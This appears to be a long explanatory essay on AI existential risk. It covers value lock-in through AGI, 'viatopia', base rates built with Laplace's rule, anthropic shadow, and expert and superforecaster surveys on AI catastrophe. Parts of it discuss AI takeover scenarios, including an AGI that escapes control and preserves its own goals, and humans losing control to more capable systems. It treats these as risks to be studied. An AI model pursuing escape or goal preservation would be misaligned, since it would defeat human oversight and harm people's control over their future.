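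Using AGI to preserve a political system also depends on alignment. If nobody can make an AGI that reliably keeps the goals it was given, no one can use one to keep a tyrant in power forever or to protect a democracy's constitution. But an AGI that escaped control might be able to preserve its own goals by the same methods.

A ruler needn't have all the technology at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more, doubling the period each time. To have a chance of lasting for ever, it must also reduce its risk of failure fast enough from one step to the next. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the government has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps, which would take 10,230 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance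 of failure starts at 10% and halves at each step, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

### Why early events would matter more

These methods work equally well for good and bad regimes. An AGI could enforce a ban on slavery or a law that made one family's rule permanent, and Stalin's copies would have used the same technology to preserve his dictatorship. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States could turn out to have shaped the far future, if their country leads in superintelligence and builds lasting institutions on its liberal ideals.

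In a simple model, lock-in makes a society's long-run future depend on how it started. The model ignores extinction and assumes that in each century a humane society has a 20% chance of becoming inhumane, while an inhumane one has a 10% chance of becoming humane. Without lock-in, the society will be humane a third of the time in the long run, wherever it began. After 1,000 years, the probability that it is humane is 35% if it started out humane and 32% if it didn't. If instead whatever state exists after one century becomes permanent, a society that started out humane has an 80% chance of being humane forever, and one that didn't has a 10% chance.

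In this model, lock-in makes the starting point matter far more, but it doesn't by itself favour humane societies or tyrannies. It raises the probability of a humane future only if society has more than a one-in-three chance of being humane when lock-in happens.

However, people who want lock-in may not be equally common in humane and inhumane societies. Suppose each kind of society has a 5% chance per century of making itself permanent. A society that starts out humane then has a 43% chance of becoming permanently humane. If humane societies are more reluctant to bind their descendants, and their chance per century is only 1%, the 43% falls to 13%.

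MacAskill gives some reasons to expect such an imbalance. People who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also answers to nobody and can avoid anyone who might change his mind. But a democracy that feared a fascist takeover might think it reckless not to make itself permanent.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. As a rough illustration, suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today. Events this century would reduce the variance by a third if they moved the odds to about 79% to 21%, in either direction. A good deal would still be undecided, and the estimate is one person's judgement.

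### Fixing values now or later

Making today's values permanent would protect them from harmful drift, but it would also prevent moral improvement. If the British Empire had been able to make its laws permanent in 1700, slavery might still be legal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in our best guesses risks preserving errors we can't yet see. He also suggests that moral progress may need new generations who grow up free to disagree with their elders. People who could choose their children's values might unintentionally remove that source of progress.

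Whether it is better to wait before fixing values depends on how much people would learn and what might go wrong in the meantime. For illustration, suppose that fixing today's values would give a 40% chance of a humane future, while fixing the values people will hold in a century would give 70%. If there is a 20% risk that tyranny or catastrophe rules out a humane future before then, waiting gives a 56% chance and is the better choice. If that risk is 50%, waiting gives only 35%. The two choices are equally good when the risk is about 43%.

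These numbers apply to an all-or-nothing choice, but a society could make a few protections permanent, such as bans on slavery and torture, and leave everything else open. It could also make commitments that expire, which MacAskill includes among the ways of keeping options open. Even a short list of permanent rules carries some danger, though, because agreement on minimal moral norms could, he warns, lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in.

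### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes that society aim for a good position to make decisions from. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Society can aim for this without knowing its final destination, just as people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go. MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time without any view of where society should head.

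The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health and freedom of thought, that people have reason to want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would have these goods, keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. One version is the "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity works out what kind of society would be best. *Why viatopia is important* describes how society might get there by repeatedly extending a global constitutional convention as people noticed more questions to settle, using each extension to secure the next.

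The precise definition of a viatopia doesn't quite match the reassuring description. In a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify. A safe and happy society that was certain never to leave the solar system would fail on any view that values good lives in proportion to their number, even when that number is vast. For someone who mainly wants a humane future, the list of conditions is more useful than the definition.

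In the discussion below the essay, David Mathers asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with climbing to higher ground partly answers this, because it is easier to see that a nuclear war would ruin most plans than to say which plan is best. Mathers also pointed out that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. This is a serious gap, because a single ruler could close off the options that a viatopia is meant to keep open.

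Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer. A viatopia is supposed to let better arguments win, but people disagree about which arguments are better, and he thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect well on their values. He doubts that AI will help enough, and suspects that people often adopt moral views to gain status. If he is right, a long reflection could end with everyone confidently agreeing on a mistake. That would be less harmful if the reflection only had to produce a humane society rather than a near-best one, because a humane society requires much less moral agreement.

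Another commenter, Simon, asked what a viatopian would do differently from someone who just solved urgent problems. He suggested that competitive markets, with suitable taxes and redistribution, might be the best route. Ord replied that markets alone can be efficient even if one person flourishes and eight billion live in misery. Tristan Katz thought that if the transition to superintelligence is dangerous, the priority should be to delay it, and that attractive visions of what follows might mislead people.

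A reader of Forethought's newsletter wondered whether society should ever leave viatopia or always treat its answers as provisional. A society that kept its answers provisional could always correct its mistakes, but it could also make new ones. If there were a 1% chance each century that people would permanently abolish the protections that made their society humane, those protections would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If no one could change the protections, that danger would disappear, but any mistakes in them would also be permanent.

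## Base rates from history

Nobody has measured the chance that a society will abolish its own protections within a century, so the 1% in that example was invented. Forecasters who want an observed number usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had accidents.

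*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies base rates to superhuman AI. It cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current case, if people use both methods with equal skill. The best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

But "similar drivers" could mean drivers in the same city, of the same age or with the same car. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, suggests that such choices might change an accident estimate by about 20%, a difference an insurer can tolerate. Political events leave more room for choice. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could be classed with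 failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Advanced AI is even harder to classify because it is a new technology but may also be a new and more capable kind of agent, and the history of new technologies is very different from the history of powerful newcomers.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after k successes in n cases if, before seeing any of them, we considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The probability that the next case succeeds is

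(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With no cases at all, this gives 1/2. It never reaches 0 or 1, however long the run of failures or successes.

Two invented counts show how it works. In one class, 24 earlier technologies all had good results, so the next one has a 25/26 chance of a good result, or 96%. In the other, 8 groups met a more powerful rival and only 1 fared well, so the next group has a 2/10 chance, or 20%. Someone who thinks both classes tell us something about AI can take a weighted average:

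| Weight on the 24 technologies | Probability of a good result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 10% | 28% |

If historians found another 24 successful technologies, the 96% would rise to 98%, and the average at equal weights would rise from 58% to 59%. Cutting the weight on technologies from 50% to 25% would lower the average by 19 points. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much each class resembles AI, and counting more cases within a class cannot settle it.

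Pooling all 32 cases gives 26/34, or 76%. This is still a choice of weights, because treating every case as equally relevant gives the longer list more influence. Anyone could lengthen the list of technologies by counting the steam train and the steamship separately. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 24 technologies succeeded for the same few reasons, they may provide no more evidence than three independent successes, which would give 80% for the technologies alone.

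Freitas-Groff's estimates for human extinction show how far the choice of class matters with real data. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years of superhuman AGI:

| Reference class | Average | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats of extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Incidents with AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
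| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | almost 0 to 59% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| The arrival of a much more capable species or genus | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even with Freitas-Groff's weights, the overall result depends on how he averages. An ordinary average gives about 4%, while a geometric average of the odds, which small estimates lower much more, gives about 0.03%. He calls the exercise rough and intends the numbers as a starting point.

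### Surviving nature

The best data on human survival concern natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use that fact to limit how dangerous nature can be. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt).

If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a 10% chance, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If we count from the start of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of survival is 1 in 870,000.

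Unlike a list of known hazards, this method covers dangers that nobody has thought of. Other evidence fits the result. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, get a looser limit from Laplace's rule. Natural causes have not ended humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the chance that they will do so in the next century is at most about 1/102, or 1%. Starting the count 200,000 years ago would give 2,000 centuries and a chance of 0.05%. The 1% figure is enough for their argument that if humans die out in the next century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause.

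Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that this conclusion guarantees nothing about dangers our ancestors didn't face. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, then even his lower estimate implies that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together. Survival is also a low standard for a humane future, since humanity survived centuries of famine and slavery.

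### Earlier technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Over the two centuries in which these spread, average income worldwide rose more than tenfold and life expectancy at birth rose from around 30 years to over 70. Many people feared the new machines, and some lost their livelihoods to them, but their descendants have far more choice about how to live. If AI is the next technology of this kind, it should probably turn out well too.

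There is strong evidence that new technologies have improved people's material welfare, but we don't yet know how some of them will turn out. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, so it is too early to count them as a technology that humanity survived.

It is also hard to derive a low extinction risk from a record that contains no extinctions. Freitas-Groff lists inventions that would have seemed threatening when new and uses a variant of Laplace's rule, (k + 1/2)/(n + 1), which gives extreme rates more weight from the start. His lowest estimate, 0.6% per invention, comes from 81 inventions and no extinctions. Laplace's own rule would give 1.2% from the same history. Counting broad categories instead of individual inventions leaves far fewer cases and raises the estimate to about 6%. Even a true risk of 5.5% per invention would leave a 1% chance of surviving all 81, so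 the record can't rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

### Failed predictions of doom

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed far fewer. Religious leaders have announced many dates for the end of the world, all of them wrong. A sceptic can reasonably group warnings about AI with these predictions.

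Failed warnings of disaster count more heavily against new ones if they gave disaster a high probability. If ten people each warned of a different, independent disaster with a 50% chance of happening, and all were right about the odds, humanity had less than one chance in a thousand of escaping all ten. Its survival therefore discredits those warnings as a group. If each had put the chance at 5%, humanity had about a 60% chance of escaping all ten, so its survival is only weak evidence against them. Some warnings also fail to come true because people act on them, as governments did when they restricted the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

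Predictions of abundance also have a poor record. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. A reference class of bold predictions about technology would include predictions of both abundance and catastrophe, so it would support scepticism about AI utopias as much as about AI catastrophes.

### When something more capable arrives

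Bostrom has compared humanity's position under superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff tries to quantify the comparison. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) and two-thirds of the genera died out shortly after humans arrived. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, about 543 species of vertebrates have disappeared since 1900. At the background rate of the past two million years, about nine of the 29,400 species in the study would disappear between 1900 and 2050.

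Humans may be an unusual case. Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that drove another species to extinction, so he also divides the 50% for megafauna by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6%, and by 450 species of primate, which gives 0.1%. The right divisor depends on whether AGI would resemble the arrival of humans or the arrival of a typical clever animal. The worry is about systems that can do almost any task, so humans seem a much closer match, and dividing by 450 probably gives too low an estimate.

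A better objection is that AI developers design their systems, and mammoths had no such influence over the people who hunted them. Developers choose what their systems learn from, test them and can withdraw the ones that behave badly. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a reason his figures could be too high, but he leans slightly towards thinking them too low, because an AI might far exceed human intelligence and go on to improve itself.

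Extinction estimates also leave out much of what people fear. Humans could survive but lose control, just as gorillas still exist but don't decide what happens to their forests. Freitas-Groff therefore separately estimates how much of humanity's resources AGI would control, based on the shares that humans, governments, companies and current technology have taken. His averages across classes are roughly 16% to 26%, well above any of his averages for extinction. These figures are not probabilities of an inhumane future, because an AI that controlled those resources might still use them as people wished.

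Human history contains similar encounters between stronger and weaker societies. The Americas lost most of their Indigenous population in the century and a half after 1492, through new diseases as well as war, forced labour and the loss of land. AI systems do not carry diseases, and they would not necessarily compete for what people need. Some weaker societies also escaped conquest. Japan stayed independent in the nineteenth century partly by copying Western industry and weapons, much as humane groups would copy their rivals under the strategy-stealing assumption. Conquests may also be easier to remember than encounters that ended in trade, which would make a casually assembled list too gloomy. But examples of powerful people treating weaker ones terribly are easy to find, even though these encounters were between members of one species who could talk to each other.

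### How unusual democracy is

A human-centred future requires people at large to keep control, and democracy is the main way they do so today. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since the first ones appeared. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, with a serious setback in the middle. Ancient Greece had a democratic period of similar length before it ended, and witch-hunting in Europe also rose and disappeared within about two centuries. Garfinkel concludes that, on this evidence, a major decline in democracy over the next thousand years is more likely than not.

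Laplace's rule gives very different answers depending on which centuries we count. If democracy was widespread in 2 of the 50 centuries since states began, the chance that it will be widespread in the next century is 3/52, or 6%. If we count only the two centuries since industry began to spread, and score both as democratic, the chance is 3/4. The second sample is tiny, but the first consists mostly of farming societies that no longer exist in most of the world. One reader of Garfinkel's essay wanted a third reference class, social trends that had already lasted two hundred years. Some of those trends reversed and others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, continued for well over a thousand years, but nobody has compiled a representative list of them.

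Early democracy may also have been more common than a count of states suggests. A Cato Institute review of work by the political scientist David Stasavage describes it in European city-states and the American colonies. Colonial governors had to consult the settlers because labour was scarce, land was plentiful and the governors had no officials to impose their will. Where conquerors took over a well-run state, as the early caliphs did in Iraq and the Mongols in China, government by assembly died out.

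This evidence makes the historical record look better but the outlook for AI worse. Capable AI could give rulers an excellent bureaucracy while making human labour plentiful relative to demand. Garfinkel reaches a similar conclusion from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that industry made elites less afraid of democracy and more afraid of refusing it, because factories are harder to divide up than estates, and mass armies and crowded cities let ordinary people threaten their rulers. Automation could remove those threats and leave a large class of people who live on state payments and have good reason to demand redistribution. Garfinkel has limited confidence in such theories because they are hard to confirm.

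### What farming did to people and animals

Farming spread even though it left many early farmers in worse health. In many regions, though not all, their skeletons are shorter than those of earlier hunter-gatherers and have more tooth decay and more signs of infection or poor diet.

Skeletons can be a misleading record of health, because a disease marks the bones only if the patient lives long enough. People with damaged bones may have been sick for years, while people with undamaged bones may have died quickly. Anthropologists call this the osteological paradox. It weakens the comparison but doesn't reverse it, since many of the farmers were also shorter.

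The result depends even more on when we judge it. Farming had made most people's lives harder after a few thousand years, but after about twelve thousand it had made it possible for billions of people to live longer than any hunter-gatherers did on average. If AI followed the same course, the long-run result might be humane, but hundreds of generations could live badly first, and a lock-in during that time would make those bad conditions permanent.

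Modern farming raises the question of whose welfare to count. The wealth that lengthened human lives also let people buy much more meat, and producers met the demand with factory farms. The animals slaughtered for food in 2012 outnumbered living people by more than nine to one. Six of the 24 invented successes might be technologies, such as antibiotics, refrigeration and artificial fertiliser, that did a great deal to make factory farming possible. If we score those six as failures, the record drops from 24 out of 24 to 18 out of 24, and Laplace's rule gives 73% instead of 96%.

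In defence of abundance, rich societies have also passed the strictest animal welfare laws, and they can better afford to replace meat. Factory farming may be temporary, as early farmers' poor health was. But moral progress among people has not ended it so far, and factory farming is the closest precedent for what might happen to digital minds.

### Looking back from a world that survived

Bostrom's warning that only survivors can examine their own history also applies to some of these counts. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make certain disasters look rarer than they are. They use "shadow" to mean the histories that left nobody to observe them.

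In their model, which *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) set out in an earlier form, each period of history has a chance P of a huge volcanic eruption, and people have a chance Q of surviving one. Among the histories with survivors, the share of periods with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk by counting past eruptions would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If no one could survive an eruption, observers would always count zero.

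In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the formula but not the conclusion. Suppose, for example, that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. If the true risk is 50% per period, the chance that exactly one eruption occurs and people survive it is about 0.05%. If the true risk is 1/11, the chance is about 3.9%. The record is therefore about 72 times as likely under the lower risk, so the survivors are right to trust the record.

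The shadow appears only if we take survival for granted. Among people who survive 11 periods, finding a single eruption is about four times as likely if the risk is 50% as if it is 1/11. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the risk is 1/11. Thomas argues that we have to count both pieces of evidence, and that believers in the shadow leave out survival.

Thomas rejects the objection that survivors can't treat their survival as evidence because they could not have observed anything else. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance and could have found everyone there dead. She finds them alive and concludes that fatal eruptions are probably rare. The people on Earth know everything she knows about its volcanoes, and being human tells them nothing more about the risk, so they should draw the same conclusion. He admits that this depends on disputed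 views about how to reason from one's own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that also rejects the objection, describes its conclusion as "extremely uncertain".

Even if the effect is real, it may be small for human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how their limits on natural risk change if a species needs time to develop science before it can study its past. If science could develop at any time, the limits change by less than a factor of two. This is because, in a very dangerous world, most species that survived long enough to study their past would have developed science early, and so would see a short history. The limits fail only if science is very unlikely to develop early. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake.

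Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem for events that would destroy the planet. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculate with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than once in a billion years. Like the human record, this estimate covers only dangers that people don't create.

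The anthropic shadow affects the record of natural disasters, inventions that might have killed everyone and failed predictions of extinction, but not the evidence from dictatorships, conquests or factory farms, because those left many people alive to record them.

### Machines that needed people

A base rate applies to a new case only if the causes of the past outcomes are still present. Past technologies depended on human labour and decisions, which gave people much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. If advanced AI makes both human labour and decisions unnecessary, it will lack two of the features that may have made earlier technologies benign.

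Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no suitable reference class for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. They write that we can learn nothing from past animal extinctions, industrial revolutions or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that we can draw qualitative lessons from such cases, but object to governments restricting people's freedom based on probability estimates that nobody can justify.

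Their objection is strongest against a precise figure based on a single reference class. But asking why a class might not fit AI can also suggest better ones. For instance, states that live on oil revenue would be a closer comparison for an automated economy than the steam engine is, because they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes than other states do. The comparison is still imperfect, since even an oil state needs soldiers and officials. Many oil states are autocracies, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to the oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions in place before the money arrives may matter a good deal.

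You can then use the weights on the two invented classes to express a belief about causes. If you think there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will keep depending on people in the ways that made earlier technologies benign, you might give the 24 technologies a weight of 30% and the encounters with stronger rivals 70%. The result is 43%. Evidence about how quickly firms stop needing human workers and managers should change these weights, but another example of a successful steam-age machine should not.

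### Moving away from the starting point

Base rates can show how much evidence a confident forecast needs. With equal weights on the two classes, the starting probability of a good result is 58%. To raise it to 99%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 70 times as likely if the future will be good as if it won't. To lower it to 1%, she needs evidence that favors a bad future by a factor of about 140. Someone who trusts only the class of encounters with stronger rivals starts at 20%, and still needs evidence that favors a bad future by a factor of 25 to reach 1%.

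In the earlier illustration, a good result on an alignment test was at most twice as likely from an aligned system as from a misaligned one. The factor needed here is larger, though a long argument can feel strong enough to justify it.

Freitas-Groff finds that most of his reference classes don't support a chance of doom above 50%. He also finds that they give a case for concern that doesn't rely on speculation, since different ways of combining them put the risk of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Those who think extinction is almost certain, or that the risk is practically zero, need specific evidence about AI to support an estimate outside that range.

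## What experts and forecasters estimate

People who work on AI may have evidence about it that they couldn't easily set out as an argument. Surveys are an attempt to collect their judgement as numbers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest-running series. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

### Five kinds of outcome

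AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then give probabilities that add up to 100% for five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

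In 2016, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, according to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created*. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the 2,704 answers from 2023.

| Long-run impact on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
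| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for a single outcome, and a different person may be in the middle each time. In 2023, respondents on average gave good outcomes a 52% chance, bad ones 27% and neutral ones 21%, which does add up to 100%.

In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

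The median probability that respondents gave to an "extremely good" outcome halved between 2016 and 2023. The drop may reflect a change in who was surveyed rather than anyone changing their mind, since the 2016 survey had 352 respondents from two conferences and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six.

### The answers of December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

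Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Across this and two other versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Answers changed less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises just above half, even if few answers have changed. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

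The mean is higher than the median because of the very high answers. Suppose five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the real 2023 answers. Someone who thought each of the five equally likely to be right should use the mean, while someone who suspected that the highest answer was careless might prefer the median. The real answers were about as spread out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

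That paper also reports language models' answers to the same question, which had a mean of 10.2%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The closer agreement isn't evidence of better knowledge, because models that learn from much the same text tend to repeat the same opinions. A few hundred models may therefore provide only a handful of independent estimates.

The researchers also came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2016 they gave it an even chance of existing by 2061, in 2023 by 2047 and in 2024 by 2042. They disagreed about which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

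Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws its names from.

### Experts and superforecasters

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore compares experts with "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that brought the two groups together from June to October 2022 and covered several dangers, including AI.

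The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction here meant a population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI caused the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for experts.

FRI now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 wave that again asked about the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. The medians appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article:

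| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' estimate of 5% is less than half the 12% given by the tournament's experts, but these were different groups, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The superforecasters' estimate has hardly changed.

A panel's median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. About half of the uncertainty could therefore remain even if every expert agreed.

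### From a century to a year

Forecasts for different periods are easier to compare as yearly rates. Let P be the probability of an event by 2100 and p its yearly risk. With about 75 years to go and a constant p, the earlier survival formula gives

1 − P = (1 − p)^75.

Solving for p gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/75).

| Forecast | P by 2100 | Yearly rate | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters (2022) | 0.38% | 0.005% | 20,000 |
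| More than 10% killed, superforecasters (2026) | 2.4% | 0.032% | 3,100 |
| Extinction, AI experts (2022) | 3% | 0.041% | 2,500 |
| More than 10% killed, experts (2026) | 5% | 0.068% | 1,500 |
| An even chance, for comparison | 50% | 0.92% | 110 |

Humanity's long survival suggests that the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together is at most one in 87,000. Even the lowest figure is more than four times that limit.

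The risk may change over time, and the panel's forecasts for three dates show roughly how. The experts' medians imply a risk of about 0.07% a year up to 2030, 0.09% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.06% from 2050 to 2100. The superforecasters' medians imply about 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.03%. Neither group's figures show the steep fall that a lasting future requires. If the experts' last rate continued for ever, humanity would have a 54% chance of going 1,000 years without such a catastrophe and a 0.2% chance of going 10,000. However, the panel didn't make forecasts that far ahead, and some members may expect the danger to end soon after 2100, which a group's median can't show.

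The main AI Impacts question has no end date, so its answers can't be converted to an annual rate. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was within the next 100 years. Their median answer was 5%, or about 0.05% a year. That is close to the panel's rate, although the panel's rate is for a different outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity.

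### A million deaths or a lost future

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from MIT, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and receive feedback between rounds. The experts judged that, if business continues as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030.

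FRI's median expert gave 0.3% for the same date. The two results are compatible because the Delphi study set a much lower threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. FRI's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people. Society could lose $100 billion every year without its long-run trajectory changing, so these percentages can't be used as the odds of an existential catastrophe.

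There is also no simple way to combine the study's risk estimates. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they were all aspects of a single possible event. The study's categories overlap, since an AI system with dangerous capabilities might carry out a cyberattack.

Even in a scenario with pragmatic measures to reduce the dangers, the experts gave each of five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. At least the last two could make the future inhumane without killing anyone.

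### Individual estimates

Individual estimates that reach the news tend to be much higher than the panels' medians. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*

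Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss in an interview series that the non-profit Palisade Research released in autumn 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

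The estimates cover different periods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and Irving's 50% by 2100 is 0.92%. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a slightly higher annual risk, and at that rate the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 55%. He may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years, in which case his figure for the century would be lower than 55%.

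The interviewees aren't a representative sample. Palisade approached them through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that most of those who agreed had something to say. Employees may also have mixed motives. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

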